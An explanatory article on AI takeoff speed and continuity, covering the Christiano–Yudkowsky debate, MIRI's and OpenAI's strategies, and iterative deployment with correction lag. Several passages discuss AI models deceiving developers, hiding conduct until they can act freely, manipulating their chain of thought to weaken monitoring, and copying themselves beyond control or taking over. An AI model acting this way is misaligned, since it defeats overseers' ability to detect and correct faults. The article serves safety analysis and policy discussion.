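# Takeoff continuity and learning from deployment in plans for the AI transition

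## What do takeoff, continuity and learning from deployment mean?

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, the usual name for AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual work. Nobody knows how long a takeoff would last, and some people don't expect one at all. The length matters because engineers usually make a new technology safe by building it, watching how it fails and rebuilding it, which takes time.

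The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the classic definition of takeoff speed as the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. Bostrom called a takeoff of decades or centuries slow, and one of minutes, hours or days fast. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra objects that both endpoints are hard to pin down. People who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, the usual name for human-level AI) within a year or two often have a mild version of it in mind, so they start measuring earlier and forecast a longer takeoff.

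Forecasters deal with this by picking milestones. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, measures takeoff from the "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates coding, to superintelligence. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, starts at the same milestone but stops at AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan adopts the group's estimate that this stretch would last 1.5 years at full speed. The choice of milestones can change the estimated length of takeoff considerably. Tom Davidson's 2023 model gave about three years for the climb from AI that can do 20 per cent of human cognitive work to AI that can do nearly all of it. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he guesses that the further step from AGI to superintelligence would take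 less than a year, unless humanity chooses to go slower.

Davidson also separates a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact, which may not happen together. In the "fast" scenario that Cotra describes, AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months while physical technology hardly changes. Centuries' worth of inventions then follow in months, weeks or even days. People outside the AI companies would see little of this until very late.

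### Steps, slopes and the calendar

Arguments about takeoff tend to conflate three properties: how long it lasts, whether capability jumps relative to inputs such as computing power, and whether AI speeds up further AI progress. These can vary independently. Suppose superintelligence needs only three times the computing power of the first human-level AI, and a company triples its computing power every year. Takeoff then lasts one year, without a jump in capability or any speedup from AI.

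Continuity is the absence of large jumps in general capability relative to inputs. In *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit explains the idea with two curves that look like cliffs. One is a step function, which jumps from a low value to a high one with nothing in between. The other looks the same from a distance but is actually an extremely steep slope that passes through every value in between.

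If progress is continuous, there are intermediate systems between weak and dangerous ones. One might be a little better than people in some field but still bad at planning a catastrophe. Another might have begun to deceive its developers, but clumsily. Kulveit imagines a large model whose developers test it throughout training on "tripwires", tasks that probe for deception. Under continuous progress, the model does not go from hopeless at deception to lethal in one training step. The developers see the clumsy attempts first, can test remedies on them, and can slow down or halt if progress speeds up. If progress is discontinuous, methods that worked on weaker systems usually fail on stronger ones, and developers get no warning. Kulveit adds that "continuity does not imply safety". Even if developers aligned every system well (got it to pursue the goals they intend), humanity could still end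 up powerless in a world it no longer understands.

Google DeepMind has built a safety strategy on a version of this idea. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call it approximate continuity, meaning roughly that "there will not be large discontinuous jumps in general AI capabilities" as long as computing power ("compute"), research effort and data grow fairly gradually. A single step from today's chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete would break the assumption. Smaller surprises would not, provided they are confined to narrow skills and rare enough to deal with using reasonable effort, and no model goes straight from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. Shah and colleagues argue that this predictability lets a developer test its safeguards as it goes along and prepare for the next few steps up in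 scale, without having to be ready for any AI, however powerful.

The assumption does not limit how fast AI progresses in calendar time. Shah and colleagues say this explicitly because they find it plausible that AI will automate AI research and so accelerate it drastically. A graph of capability against time might then look much like a jump. The curve could still be smooth if the same progress were plotted against research effort, most of which machines would by then be supplying.

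Gan's model gives a way to put numbers on this. Capability F runs from 0 (the Automated Coder) to 1 (AI that dominates top experts), and it grows at the rate φ(F) × (xK)^ε. Here K is the lab's compute, x is the share of it that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is the research productivity of an AI of capability F. In Gan's scenario compute doubles every six months, and AI at the top of the scale does research ten times as fast as AI at the bottom with the same compute. Let x stay fixed and set ε at one half, so that four times the compute doubles the speed of research. If the whole climb takes 18 months, the equation then gives these times:

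| Part of the climb | Months it takes | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 11 | 11 |
| Second quarter | 4 | 15 |
| Third quarter | 2 | 17 |
| Last quarter | 1 | 18 |

Each quarter of the scale takes exactly the same amount of research, measured as work done, including the contributions of AI and extra compute. Doubling the research doubles the gain throughout, so progress never jumps. But the lab ends up moving about 28 times as fast as it began (a factor of ten from better AI and nearly three from more compute), and it covers the upper half of the scale in three months. The example shows only that progress can be both smooth and fast; whether real AI progress is this smooth is an empirical question.

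### Why "slow takeoff" misleads

Many writers say "slow takeoff" when they mean a continuous one. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, the forum writer Raemon blames this habit for years of misunderstanding. Raemon says Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who defined slow takeoff by the pace of economic growth, popularised the term. In Raemon's account, Christiano happened to expect both smoother progress and a longer wait for powerful AI, but listeners only took in the longer wait.

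The term "slow takeoff" can mislead, because a smooth takeoff may well reach powerful AI sooner than a sudden one. If progress is smooth, AI of middling ability is already helping to build its successors, whereas a sudden takeoff tends to mean that nobody seriously applies AI to AI development until near the end. In *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares the curves of a "slow" and a "fast" takeoff and finds the slow one higher at every point, so the "slow" world has the more powerful AI on any given date. It is slower only in the sense that its curve is never as steep as the other's sudden rise. Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", and objects to "continuous" only because it has too many syllables to catch on.

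### Feedback and overhang

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI, which then builds even better AI. Shah and colleagues expect that, for the foreseeable future, AI systems will do this through the kinds of research that humans do. They do not expect a system to edit its own weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

People use "recursive self-improvement" for very different degrees of AI involvement in AI development, so one person may say it "has begun" and another that it has not while both describe the same facts. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reserves the term for AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote in *When AI builds itself* (2026), "We are not there yet". The company describes progress towards that point, from chatbots that supplied snippets of code, to agents that edited whole files,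 to the agents of 2026, which run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. A few weeks earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had applied the term to AI that merely helps to speed up AI research, which Anthropic said it was already seeing signs of. In that article, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent.

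Feedback alone does not determine how long takeoff lasts, because, as Cotra points out, the "slow" view includes a feedback loop too. On the "fast" view, automating software research is enough to drive a "software-only intelligence explosion" within months. On the "slow" view, the loop closes only when machines also do the physical work of producing AI, including making the hardware, which takes longer. Even then, Cotra expects only years between automated science and an unrecognisable world.

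A sudden rise could also come from an overhang, meaning resources that already exist but that nobody is using. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* gives the oldest sense of the word, in which plenty of computers are already available when the software for powerful AI arrives, so a great many such systems exist soon after the first. Researchers have since used the word in so many ways that one forum post, *Taboo "compute overhang"*, advises them to drop it or define it every time. The best definition the post offers is the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. In the broad sense, an overhang is any unused potential, in methods as well as chips, that could produce a jump once someone uses it. Shah and colleagues worry about one such case, in which someone outside a company finds a way to get far more out of a model already on the market, suddenly giving users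 capabilities that no one has tested for safety.

### Deployment, inside and out

Iterative deployment means releasing successive systems, learning from their use, and correcting faults before releasing the next, stronger one. Part of its appeal is that a model has many users. Shah and colleagues note that these users together will probably find any capability the company overlooked.

That benefit depends on who the users are. Public deployment makes a system available to customers or to anyone who wants it. Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, including AI research, whether or not the public can use it too. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for systems available only to the organisation that developed them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares public and internal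 deployment. A public system comes with content filters, training to refuse harmful requests, and limited permissions. Inside the company, staff often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and the system may be able to change experimental code or launch training runs. Public use leads to complaints, press reports and studies by outside researchers. Internal use produces none of these, so regulators and the public learn only what the company decides to tell them.

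Companies also use their strongest systems internally before releasing them. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before its release, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, since revised), and newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also seem to have been used internally first. Six months is twice as long as the lab in Gan's scenario needs for the upper half of the scale. Stix and colleagues think that companies may release less and less over time, since a model that speeds up AI research is most valuable to a company when its rivals cannot have it. The public would then be finding faults in systems much less capable than the ones that matter most.

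### Plans for the transition

A transition plan sets out how a company, a government or the world can get from present AI to superintelligence without catastrophe, or how to stop short of superintelligence. A full plan would say which safeguards have to be ready at which point, who checks them, and what would make the builders stop. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, every major AI company plans to have AI itself work out how to make AI safe once it becomes really dangerous. Shah and colleagues use the term "bootstrapping" for the long-run form of this plan, in which each generation of aligned AI helps to align the next. Bootstrapping needs a system that is capable enough to help but not yet beyond control, one of Kulveit's systems in between. Planners who expect a jump, or an explosion too fast to follow, rely on safeguards set up beforehand, on a halt, or on deliberately slowing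 progress.

Commenters on Kulveit's essay questioned how much continuity helps when progress is very fast. One reader imagined an algorithm that goes from preschooler level to superintelligence in 24 hours of training. This is continuous by Kulveit's definition, but the reader saw no practical difference between it and a jump. Kulveit answered that whoever controls the training can still stop it partway if oversight is already running. The reader thought that even a two-year takeoff would be too short to solve the hard safety problems, and that competition would rule out a pause. Another commenter put the boundary at the point where change outpaces one's "OODA loop", a military term for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

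To compare that cycle with the table above, suppose the lab needs four months from a fault's first appearance to a working fix in the systems then in use. In the first quarter of the climb, it has time for two full rounds of correction and most of a third. A fault that first appears in month 15, halfway up the scale, is fixed in month 19, after the takeoff has ended. How fast can progress be before a plan that relies on correcting mistakes as they appear stops working?

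## How did the 2018–2021 takeoff debate shape lab and MIRI strategy?

Researchers were debating how much warning there would be before powerful AI arrived long before they had any capable AI to learn from. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about it for weeks on a shared blog. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded, later collected their posts in a book. Yudkowsky thought a single project might build an AI that improves itself and overtakes the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected something closer to the industrial revolution, with many firms trading partial innovations and the whole economy speeding up together. MIRI's early research on how to give an AI safe goals fitted Yudkowsky's view, because that work has to be done beforehand if the first self-improving AI leaves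 no time for repairs.

### Christiano's case for a slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, then working on AI safety at OpenAI, made the gradual view checkable in his essay "Takeoff speeds" (February 2018). He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The four years must end before the one-year doubling starts. Otherwise the test would be trivial, because in a growing economy output also doubles over any four years that include a one-year doubling.

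A "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense would be far faster than anything in economic history. World output normally grows by about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in 23 or 24 years. Doubling it in four years takes growth of 19 per cent a year. If each doubling then took half as long as the one before, the one-year doubling would start six years after the start of the four-year doubling.

Christiano's main argument was that a worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so it usually comes first. He expected someone to build a slightly worse AI before anyone built an incredibly capable one, and he expected the worse one to have almost as large an impact. If investors will give a company a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was probably worth someone's while to spend half as much on an AI that could merely transform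 it, for the profits in the meantime. Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement and expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. He thought the history of technology supported him, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

It follows that weaker AI will already have changed the world before dangerous AI arrives. Christiano thought this was the real disagreement. He pictured people making decisions about AGI in a world where everything was already going crazy, while his opponents pictured a world much like 2018's, except that someone was about to gain a decisive advantage. In his world, policymakers can see what is coming and researchers can try several approaches to safety on real systems. He was still not especially reassured, because it would all happen within a few years and he thought people could easily mishandle it unless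 they prepared in advance.

### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in September 2021, in a chat with Christiano and others that MIRI published that November. He accepted that powerful AI would have precursors of some kind, but argued that they might come only hours earlier or be too weak for anyone to care about. He rejected the inference that nearly the same technology would have nearly the same effect. He pointed out that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95 per cent of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

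Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. If the number is 0.999, the reaction dies out, and after 10,000 generations less than a ten-thousandth of the original neutrons remain. Raising the number by 0.2 per cent, to 1.001, instead produces about 22,000 times as many neutrons as at the start. He also saw a threshold in the incentives of a deceptive AI. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing will behave well because it would otherwise get caught, while one that can hide everything is free to act. A gradual improvement in its skill at deception could therefore cause a sudden change in its behaviour.

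Much of the argument was about why humans are so much more capable than chimpanzees. Human brains are roughly three times the size of chimpanzee brains and built on much the same plan, and the two lineages separated only a few million years ago, yet only humans build nuclear reactors. If AI is similar, a slightly worse version of a powerful system may be almost useless for the same work. Christiano considered this the best argument for a fast takeoff. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness in science or industry, so usefulness could jump as a side effect of something else. AI developers constantly select for usefulness, so they should find such gains early. Yudkowsky replied that a fairly small number of genetic changes had opened up a huge range of new abilities, so designs with that property exist and AI developers could stumble on one too.

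The comparison shows that such jumps are possible, but it is weak evidence about how likely they are when thousands of engineers are measuring usefulness at every step. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's answer critically but moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He also doubted that even fully resolving the debate would change much in AI safety work, because Christiano's "continuous" takeoff was already much faster than any mainstream view predicted.

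### Where they talked past each other

Christiano wanted to measure the speed of AI progress, for instance by the computing power needed for a fixed task, by revenue, or by players' ratings in the board game Go. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could say which quantity a graph of AI progress should plot, and he found Christiano's focus on world output especially odd. In his view, regulation already held back housing, medicine and aircraft far more than a lack of cleverness did, so AI could become very capable without a matching rise in output. He expected economic growth to stay roughly normal until an AI strong enough to ignore the regulators killed everyone.

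This made the two views hard to tell apart in advance. Years of ordinary growth would fit Yudkowsky's view, but they would also fit Christiano's if powerful AI were still far off. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky predicted crazy events at the end and nothing in particular before then. Yudkowsky could not work out which events would count as fulfilling Christiano's forecast. He asked whether a chip designed with AI help would count if it let people write their research papers in half the time. Christiano said it would, but only if the whole field then moved twice as fast.

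Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed less about speed than the words "slow" and "fast" suggest. Christiano imagined AI doubling the pace of AI research, doubling it again six months later, then again after three months, and so on. Taken literally, that series (6 + 3 + 1.5 + …) adds up to 12 months. He differed from Yudkowsky about what would come before such an explosion. If some system could explode in a day, he argued, then an earlier one could have exploded in a month, so the explosion would have started with the earlier system.

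### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did manage to agree on one bet, on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He put the chance of an AI winning gold in at least one contest from 2022 to 2025 below 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent. The AI had to exist before the contest and work under its time limits. Christiano put the chance of an AI solving the contest's hardest problem at 4 per cent.

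Christiano also wrote that if he lost, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit for having put twice the probability on what happened. Without a gold medal, Christiano would have earned only an eighth of a bit, because his 92 per cent was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84. He expected a loss to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to perhaps 40 per cent, which doubles the odds, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to perhaps 50 per cent.

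In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six International Math Olympiad problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. The prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* resolved to yes, and a comment beneath Christiano's post notes that he confirmed it. Christiano's forecast for the hardest problem was more accurate, since neither model solved problem 6. A Google DeepMind system had solved problem 6 in 2024, but Christiano's rule for choosing the hardest problem selected problem 3 that year, which the system failed to solve.

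Yudkowsky clearly won the main bet, but the result is better evidence about how soon AI would be good at mathematics than about jumps in progress. Christiano had said beforehand that the bet bore little on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving. AI also didn't cross the human range in a single jump. Google DeepMind's 2024 entry had earned 28 points, one short of gold that year, though it took up to three days on some problems.

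### What changed at MIRI

MIRI changed its strategy several times between 2018 and 2021, but the argument with Christiano doesn't seem to have been the reason. In November 2018 Nate Soares, then its executive director, announced that MIRI would keep most of its new research private by default, partly because the results might help others build AGI sooner. The research aimed at what he called deconfusion, which meant developing concepts clear enough for people to think about advanced AI without talking nonsense. Two years later Malo Bourgon, then MIRI's chief operating officer, reported that this research had largely failed, and that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as MIRI's main effort.

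That report came nine months before Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano. In the reply he wrote that he was tired, had lost much of his hope, and knew of nothing he could do that he expected to save the world. In April 2022 he published a post on "death with dignity", which urged people to work on improving humanity's slim odds without expecting to succeed. A year later, in *Time*, magazine, he called for a worldwide shutdown of large AI training runs. MIRI followed in January 2024, when Bourgon, by now chief executive, put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. The new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Bourgon was still discussing such an agreement in a podcast interview in May 2026, Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?*

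Bourgon attributed MIRI's turn to policy to the poor prospects of alignment research and the new public and political interest in AI after ChatGPT. Both reasons would hold regardless of who was right about takeoff. The expectation of a fast takeoff helps explain why MIRI had put theory before experiments on existing systems, but Yudkowsky already held that expectation ten years before Christiano's essay. MIRI's later case for a halt also relies less on a sudden jump than on the claim that humanity must align a dangerously capable AI on its first attempt.

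Christiano's influence on individuals is easier to document. In comments on his essay, several readers reported that it had moved them towards expecting a continuous takeoff, though one found the arguments weaker than he had hoped and moved the other way. Ajeya Cotra and Rohin Shah both took part in the 2021 conversations, and Shah is the first author of the Google DeepMind strategy that assumes approximate continuity. So at least some of the people behind today's plans knew both sides well, though we can't tell from this whether they got their views from the debate.

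### GPT-2 and OpenAI's change of view

The dispute over influence at OpenAI concerns GPT-2, a language model. In February 2019 the company announced the model but published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It held back the largest, with 1.5 billion, saying people might misuse it to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

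Outside researchers studied the model between these steps. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of ten. The average rose from 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the largest, so the last doubling in size added very little. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the largest model's text. By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse.

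In a March 2025 statement on safety and alignment, OpenAI gave a new account of this episode. It wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive in one discontinuous moment. Someone who expects that has reason to treat today's systems with far more caution than their apparent power calls for, and OpenAI gave its handling of GPT-2 as an example. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and expected to learn from each release how to make the next one safer.

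Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and left OpenAI in 2024, objected that this rewrote history. OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared what it learned at every step. He argued that this was already iterative deployment and that none of it depended on expecting AGI to be discontinuous. He worried that if caution about GPT-2 was seen as a mistake based on a wrong theory, anyone who wanted to delay a future release would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

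The record from 2019 mostly supports Brundage. In its announcement, OpenAI cited possible misuse as its reason for withholding the full GPT-2 model, and described the decision as an experiment in how to publish AI research. Some of the company's leaders may also have expected AGI to arrive suddenly, which the announcement doesn't rule out. The lack of misuse doesn't show that the caution was excessive, because OpenAI was cautious largely to find out whether people would misuse the model.

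There is a decent circumstantial case that OpenAI's change of view was due to Christiano. He led the company's alignment work and stayed until early 2021. In February 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published an essay on planning for AGI in which he borrowed the debate's vocabulary and preferred short timelines with a slow takeoff. Altman thanked Christiano for reviewing a draft, but he also thanked MIRI's Soares, and the acknowledgements don't show whose comments made a difference. OpenAI had also been releasing models in stages since 2019 and selling access to them since 2020, well before it justified the practice in terms of takeoff, and it had commercial reasons for doing so.

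### Christiano in November 2026

Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and in November 2026 he warned of very rapid AI progress very soon. In the first of three public lectures in Toronto, described by Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, he put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later, speaking as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said there was about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year unless developers slow down. He put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent.

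Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms for now. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that his reason is that their security is too weak. A company that finds its models going wrong during an intelligence explosion may have no real option to slow down if a rival country can steal its models or methods and race ahead. Christiano thinks the security work would take months, possibly six to twelve, and admits that few people share his view. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the condition for resuming algorithm improvements as readiness in alignment as well as security.

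This is hardly a late concession to Yudkowsky on speed, since the "slow" takeoff that Christiano described in 2021 could also have ended within a year. The early date is harder to square with Christiano's view. He counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. A four-year doubling that finished at the end of 2027 would have needed growth of about 19 per cent a year since the end of 2023, and nothing like that has happened. If superintelligence arrives in 2027 and output soon doubles within a year, the takeoff will have been fast by his test. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, pointed out in 2021 that short timelines were hard to combine with Christiano's kind of slow takeoff. Christiano told Yudkowsky that he would have been wrong if AI were remaking the solar system by 2025.

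The test could also give a misleading answer. If factories and regulators held the economy back for years after superintelligence arrived, output might still double over four years before it first doubled in one. The test would then favor Christiano, even though AI had long been in control. Yudkowsky objected to measuring takeoff by output for roughly this reason.

Christiano's new position is little evidence about whether takeoff will be continuous, because it is a forecast of superintelligence, not an observation of how it arrives. His alarm comes from signs that built up over months, including hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month. He predicted visible warnings of this kind in 2018, but Yudkowsky had always allowed for precursors, so the signs don't refute Yudkowsky's view.

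The two camps now agree more on what to do than on why. MIRI wants governments to halt progress because it doesn't expect alignment research to succeed in time. Christiano wants a pause in one kind of research so that developers can still slow down later. According to Patel, he doesn't think any single current approach to controlling superintelligence has a better than even chance of working. He hopes AI systems will work out a solution during the intelligence explosion.

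In 2018 he had warned against relying on a set of plans that each work in only one simple scenario, because the real situation would probably match none of those scenarios. Mowshowitz (2026) applies much the same standard in *Quickly, There's No Time*, judging a plan bad if it needs more time than a 2027 superintelligence would leave or if it has no fallback should superintelligence take longer.

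## How is iterative deployment meant to work, and what does it require?

A gradual takeoff would give developers weaker systems to practise on before the dangerous ones arrive, and iterative deployment is a way of learning from those weaker systems. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) counts iterative deployment among the most important things OpenAI has figured out.

### The steps of the loop

Iterative deployment runs in a loop, and each step works on what the one before it produced:

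| Step | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Release | A system that has passed its tests, with limits on who can use it and how | Real use, including kinds that nobody thought to test |
| Observe | Logs, complaints, outside research | A record of failures |
| Diagnose | The failures and the events that led up to them | A probable cause for each |
| Fix | The causes | A change to the model, its filters, its permissions or the rules for users |
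| Carry over | The failures, and the fixes that worked | New tests, training methods and release conditions for the next system |

*AI Application Operations* (2026) describes two standard ways to release a new version carefully, both borrowed from ordinary software. In a canary deployment, a small share of users gets the new version first. In a shadow deployment, the new version processes real requests alongside the old one, but users see only the old one's answers. Either way, the company watches measurements that determine whether it widens the release or goes back to the old version.

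An AI agent can reach a good-looking result through bad steps, so checking its results isn't enough. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) therefore advises companies to monitor the whole record of an agent's steps. When a user reports a problem, engineers match the report to that record. They rank problems by frequency and harm to the business, and pass the highest-ranked to the people who debug them.

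The loop can also run before a model reaches the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff monitored access to a new model and saw behaviour that its tests had missed. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and restored limited access. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the separate safeguards OpenAI had by November 2026 for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

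An older case shows how developers can apply lessons from one system to the next. OpenAI began giving developers access to its language model GPT-3 in June 2020. It feared that propagandists would use the model to write long misleading articles, so it capped the length of the text the model could generate. A pilot study then showed that such caps had little effect on how often people broke the rules. Much of the misuse OpenAI found was of kinds it had hardly considered, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. Its staff built software to recognise forbidden content and also used it to clean the training data for later models.

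OpenAI described this episode in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) and admitted that it had been slow to deal with some misuse for which it had no clear policy. The loop worked reasonably well here, but the conditions were favorable. OpenAI had 21 months to learn these lessons, and it could recover from a failure like a bad advertisement for a medical product.

### OpenAI's case

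OpenAI gave its reasons for working this way in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), the essay that Christiano reviewed in draft. Because most expert predictions about AI had turned out wrong, OpenAI doubted that anyone could plan the transition "in a vacuum". It wanted to learn by deploying less powerful versions first, so that people would face as few situations as possible with only one chance to get things right. Two months later, in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), it added that no laboratory testing could predict all the ways people would use or abuse its models.

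The essay also claims a benefit for society that doesn't depend on finding faults. If the public can use each system as it is released, people learn firsthand what AI is good and bad at. The economy can adjust, and governments can write rules while mistakes still do little harm. Altman's 2026 statement makes the same argument and says that society needs time to contend with each new level of capability.

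This benefit is real, but a release only gives people experience with AI. Their time to adjust comes from the interval before the next release, which OpenAI controls only for its own systems. Releasing a product can even shorten that interval. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions. But he thinks ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off a huge increase in the use of AI and in spending on it. If that spending sped up AI progress, it left people less time to adjust to what came afterwards.

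OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) bases its case for iterative deployment on the company's newer view that progress is continuous, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If progress is continuous, developers can learn something about the next system from the current one. But it doesn't follow that a public release is the best way to learn, or that what they learn is worth the risk.

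OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift at some point, and that it would then "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment. The harms it named were helping malicious people, disrupting society and the economy, and speeding up an unsafe race. It didn't say what evidence would lead it to change its plans, so outsiders can't hold the company to this statement.

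The 2025 statement is more specific about what OpenAI might do if a model's risks became unacceptable. It could test the model in a secure setting, restrict it to trusted users, or release only the tools and technologies the AI had developed. All of these would reduce the danger, but also how much the company and the public learn.

OpenAI didn't present deployment as enough by itself. In the 2023 essay, it expected the last stages of the transition to go quickly even if the first went slowly, and said developers would probably have to coordinate to slow down at critical points. Altman wrote in 2026 that iterative deployment was not the company's only safety strategy.

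### Faults that people can see and survive

Iterative deployment prevents a serious fault from causing a catastrophe only if the fault first appears in a mild form, somebody notices it, and people can undo the damage. Developers then have to fix the fault before much stronger systems come into use. The fix has to work on those systems too, and someone has to be willing to hold them back until it does.

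The AI safety researcher John Wentworth used the same reasoning in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) to argue that safety research should concentrate on the ways the loop could break. Where people can see problems and keep working on them, he argued, humanity probably survives anyway.

A discontinuous takeoff would skip the clumsy attempts that Kulveit's tripwires are meant to catch, so the mild form would not appear. A smooth takeoff can have the same effect on the public if companies keep the intermediate systems to themselves. If capability doubles every six months and a company releases a system every 18 months, each release is eight times as capable as the last, and only the company's staff have had a chance to see the stages in between.

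Noticing a fault can take longer than the takeoff. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but gradually damaged people's brains. The harm took decades of large-scale use to show, so no short laboratory test could have revealed it. A fault that takes a year of use to become visible will likewise stay hidden throughout a six-month takeoff, however smooth that takeoff is. Engineers also usually rank problems by frequency and cost to the business, so they may give low priority to a single odd sign that a model is deceiving its users.

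Iterative deployment would stop working even in a slow takeoff if AI became better at hiding faults than people are at finding them. OpenAI has relied heavily on reading its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In *An Alien Mind*, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reports that this method is becoming less dependable because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can now do much more without writing any reasoning down. Pachocki hopes that new methods, including monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, will make up for the loss.

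Damage is easiest to undo while the company still controls the system. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public and others have copied them. Mowshowitz concludes that a company can responsibly move much faster with closed deployment than with open releases. However, switching off a model prevents only further harm, and would not remove a pathogen the model had already helped someone make.

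If takeoff soon gives AI the means to do irreversible harm, or to copy itself beyond its developers' control, there would therefore be no correctable failures to learn from. In a slow takeoff, hospitals and banks may depend on the system so heavily by the time a serious fault appears that withdrawing it would also be a disaster.

### How far AI gets before the fix arrives

Correction lag is the time from a fault's first appearance to a working fix in the systems then in use. It includes the time people take to notice the fault. If capability doubles every T months and the lag is L months, capability grows by a factor of 2^(L/T) before the fix arrives. Here are the results for a lag of three months, along with the longest lag that would keep the growth down to 1.4 times:

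| Capability doubles every | Growth during a three-month lag | Longest lag for growth of 1.4 times |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 6 months |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 3 months |
| 1 month | 8 times | 2 weeks |

Only the ratio of the lag (L) to the doubling time (T) matters. A three-month lag with yearly doublings has about the same effect as a one-week lag with monthly doublings. In the first row, developers finish the fix while the strongest systems are still much like the one they studied. In the last row, the systems that need the fix are eight times as capable as the one developers studied by the time it is ready.

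The same calculation applies to society's adaptation, which is usually slower than fixing software. Suppose a government needs two years to recognise a problem and pass a law. In that time, capability grows fourfold if it doubles every year and 16-fold if it doubles every six months.

In an accelerating takeoff T shrinks, so a lag that was harmless at the start can become fatal. Suppose capability follows the schedule Christiano imagined for the pace of AI research, with one doubling in six months, the next in three and so on, all within a year. If a fault appears at six months and the fix takes three months, capability doubles once in the meantime. If the fault appears at nine months instead, all the remaining doublings happen before the fix is ready. No real quantity can double infinitely often, but the example shows why a good record early in a takeoff is weak evidence of how it will end.

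The formula leaves out a lot, including how dangerous a system is. It treats capability as a single number, but a system could become eight times better at mathematics without becoming more dangerous, and a small gain in its ability to evade monitoring could make it much more dangerous. The formula also assumes that developers fix one fault at a time and that no repair causes a new fault.

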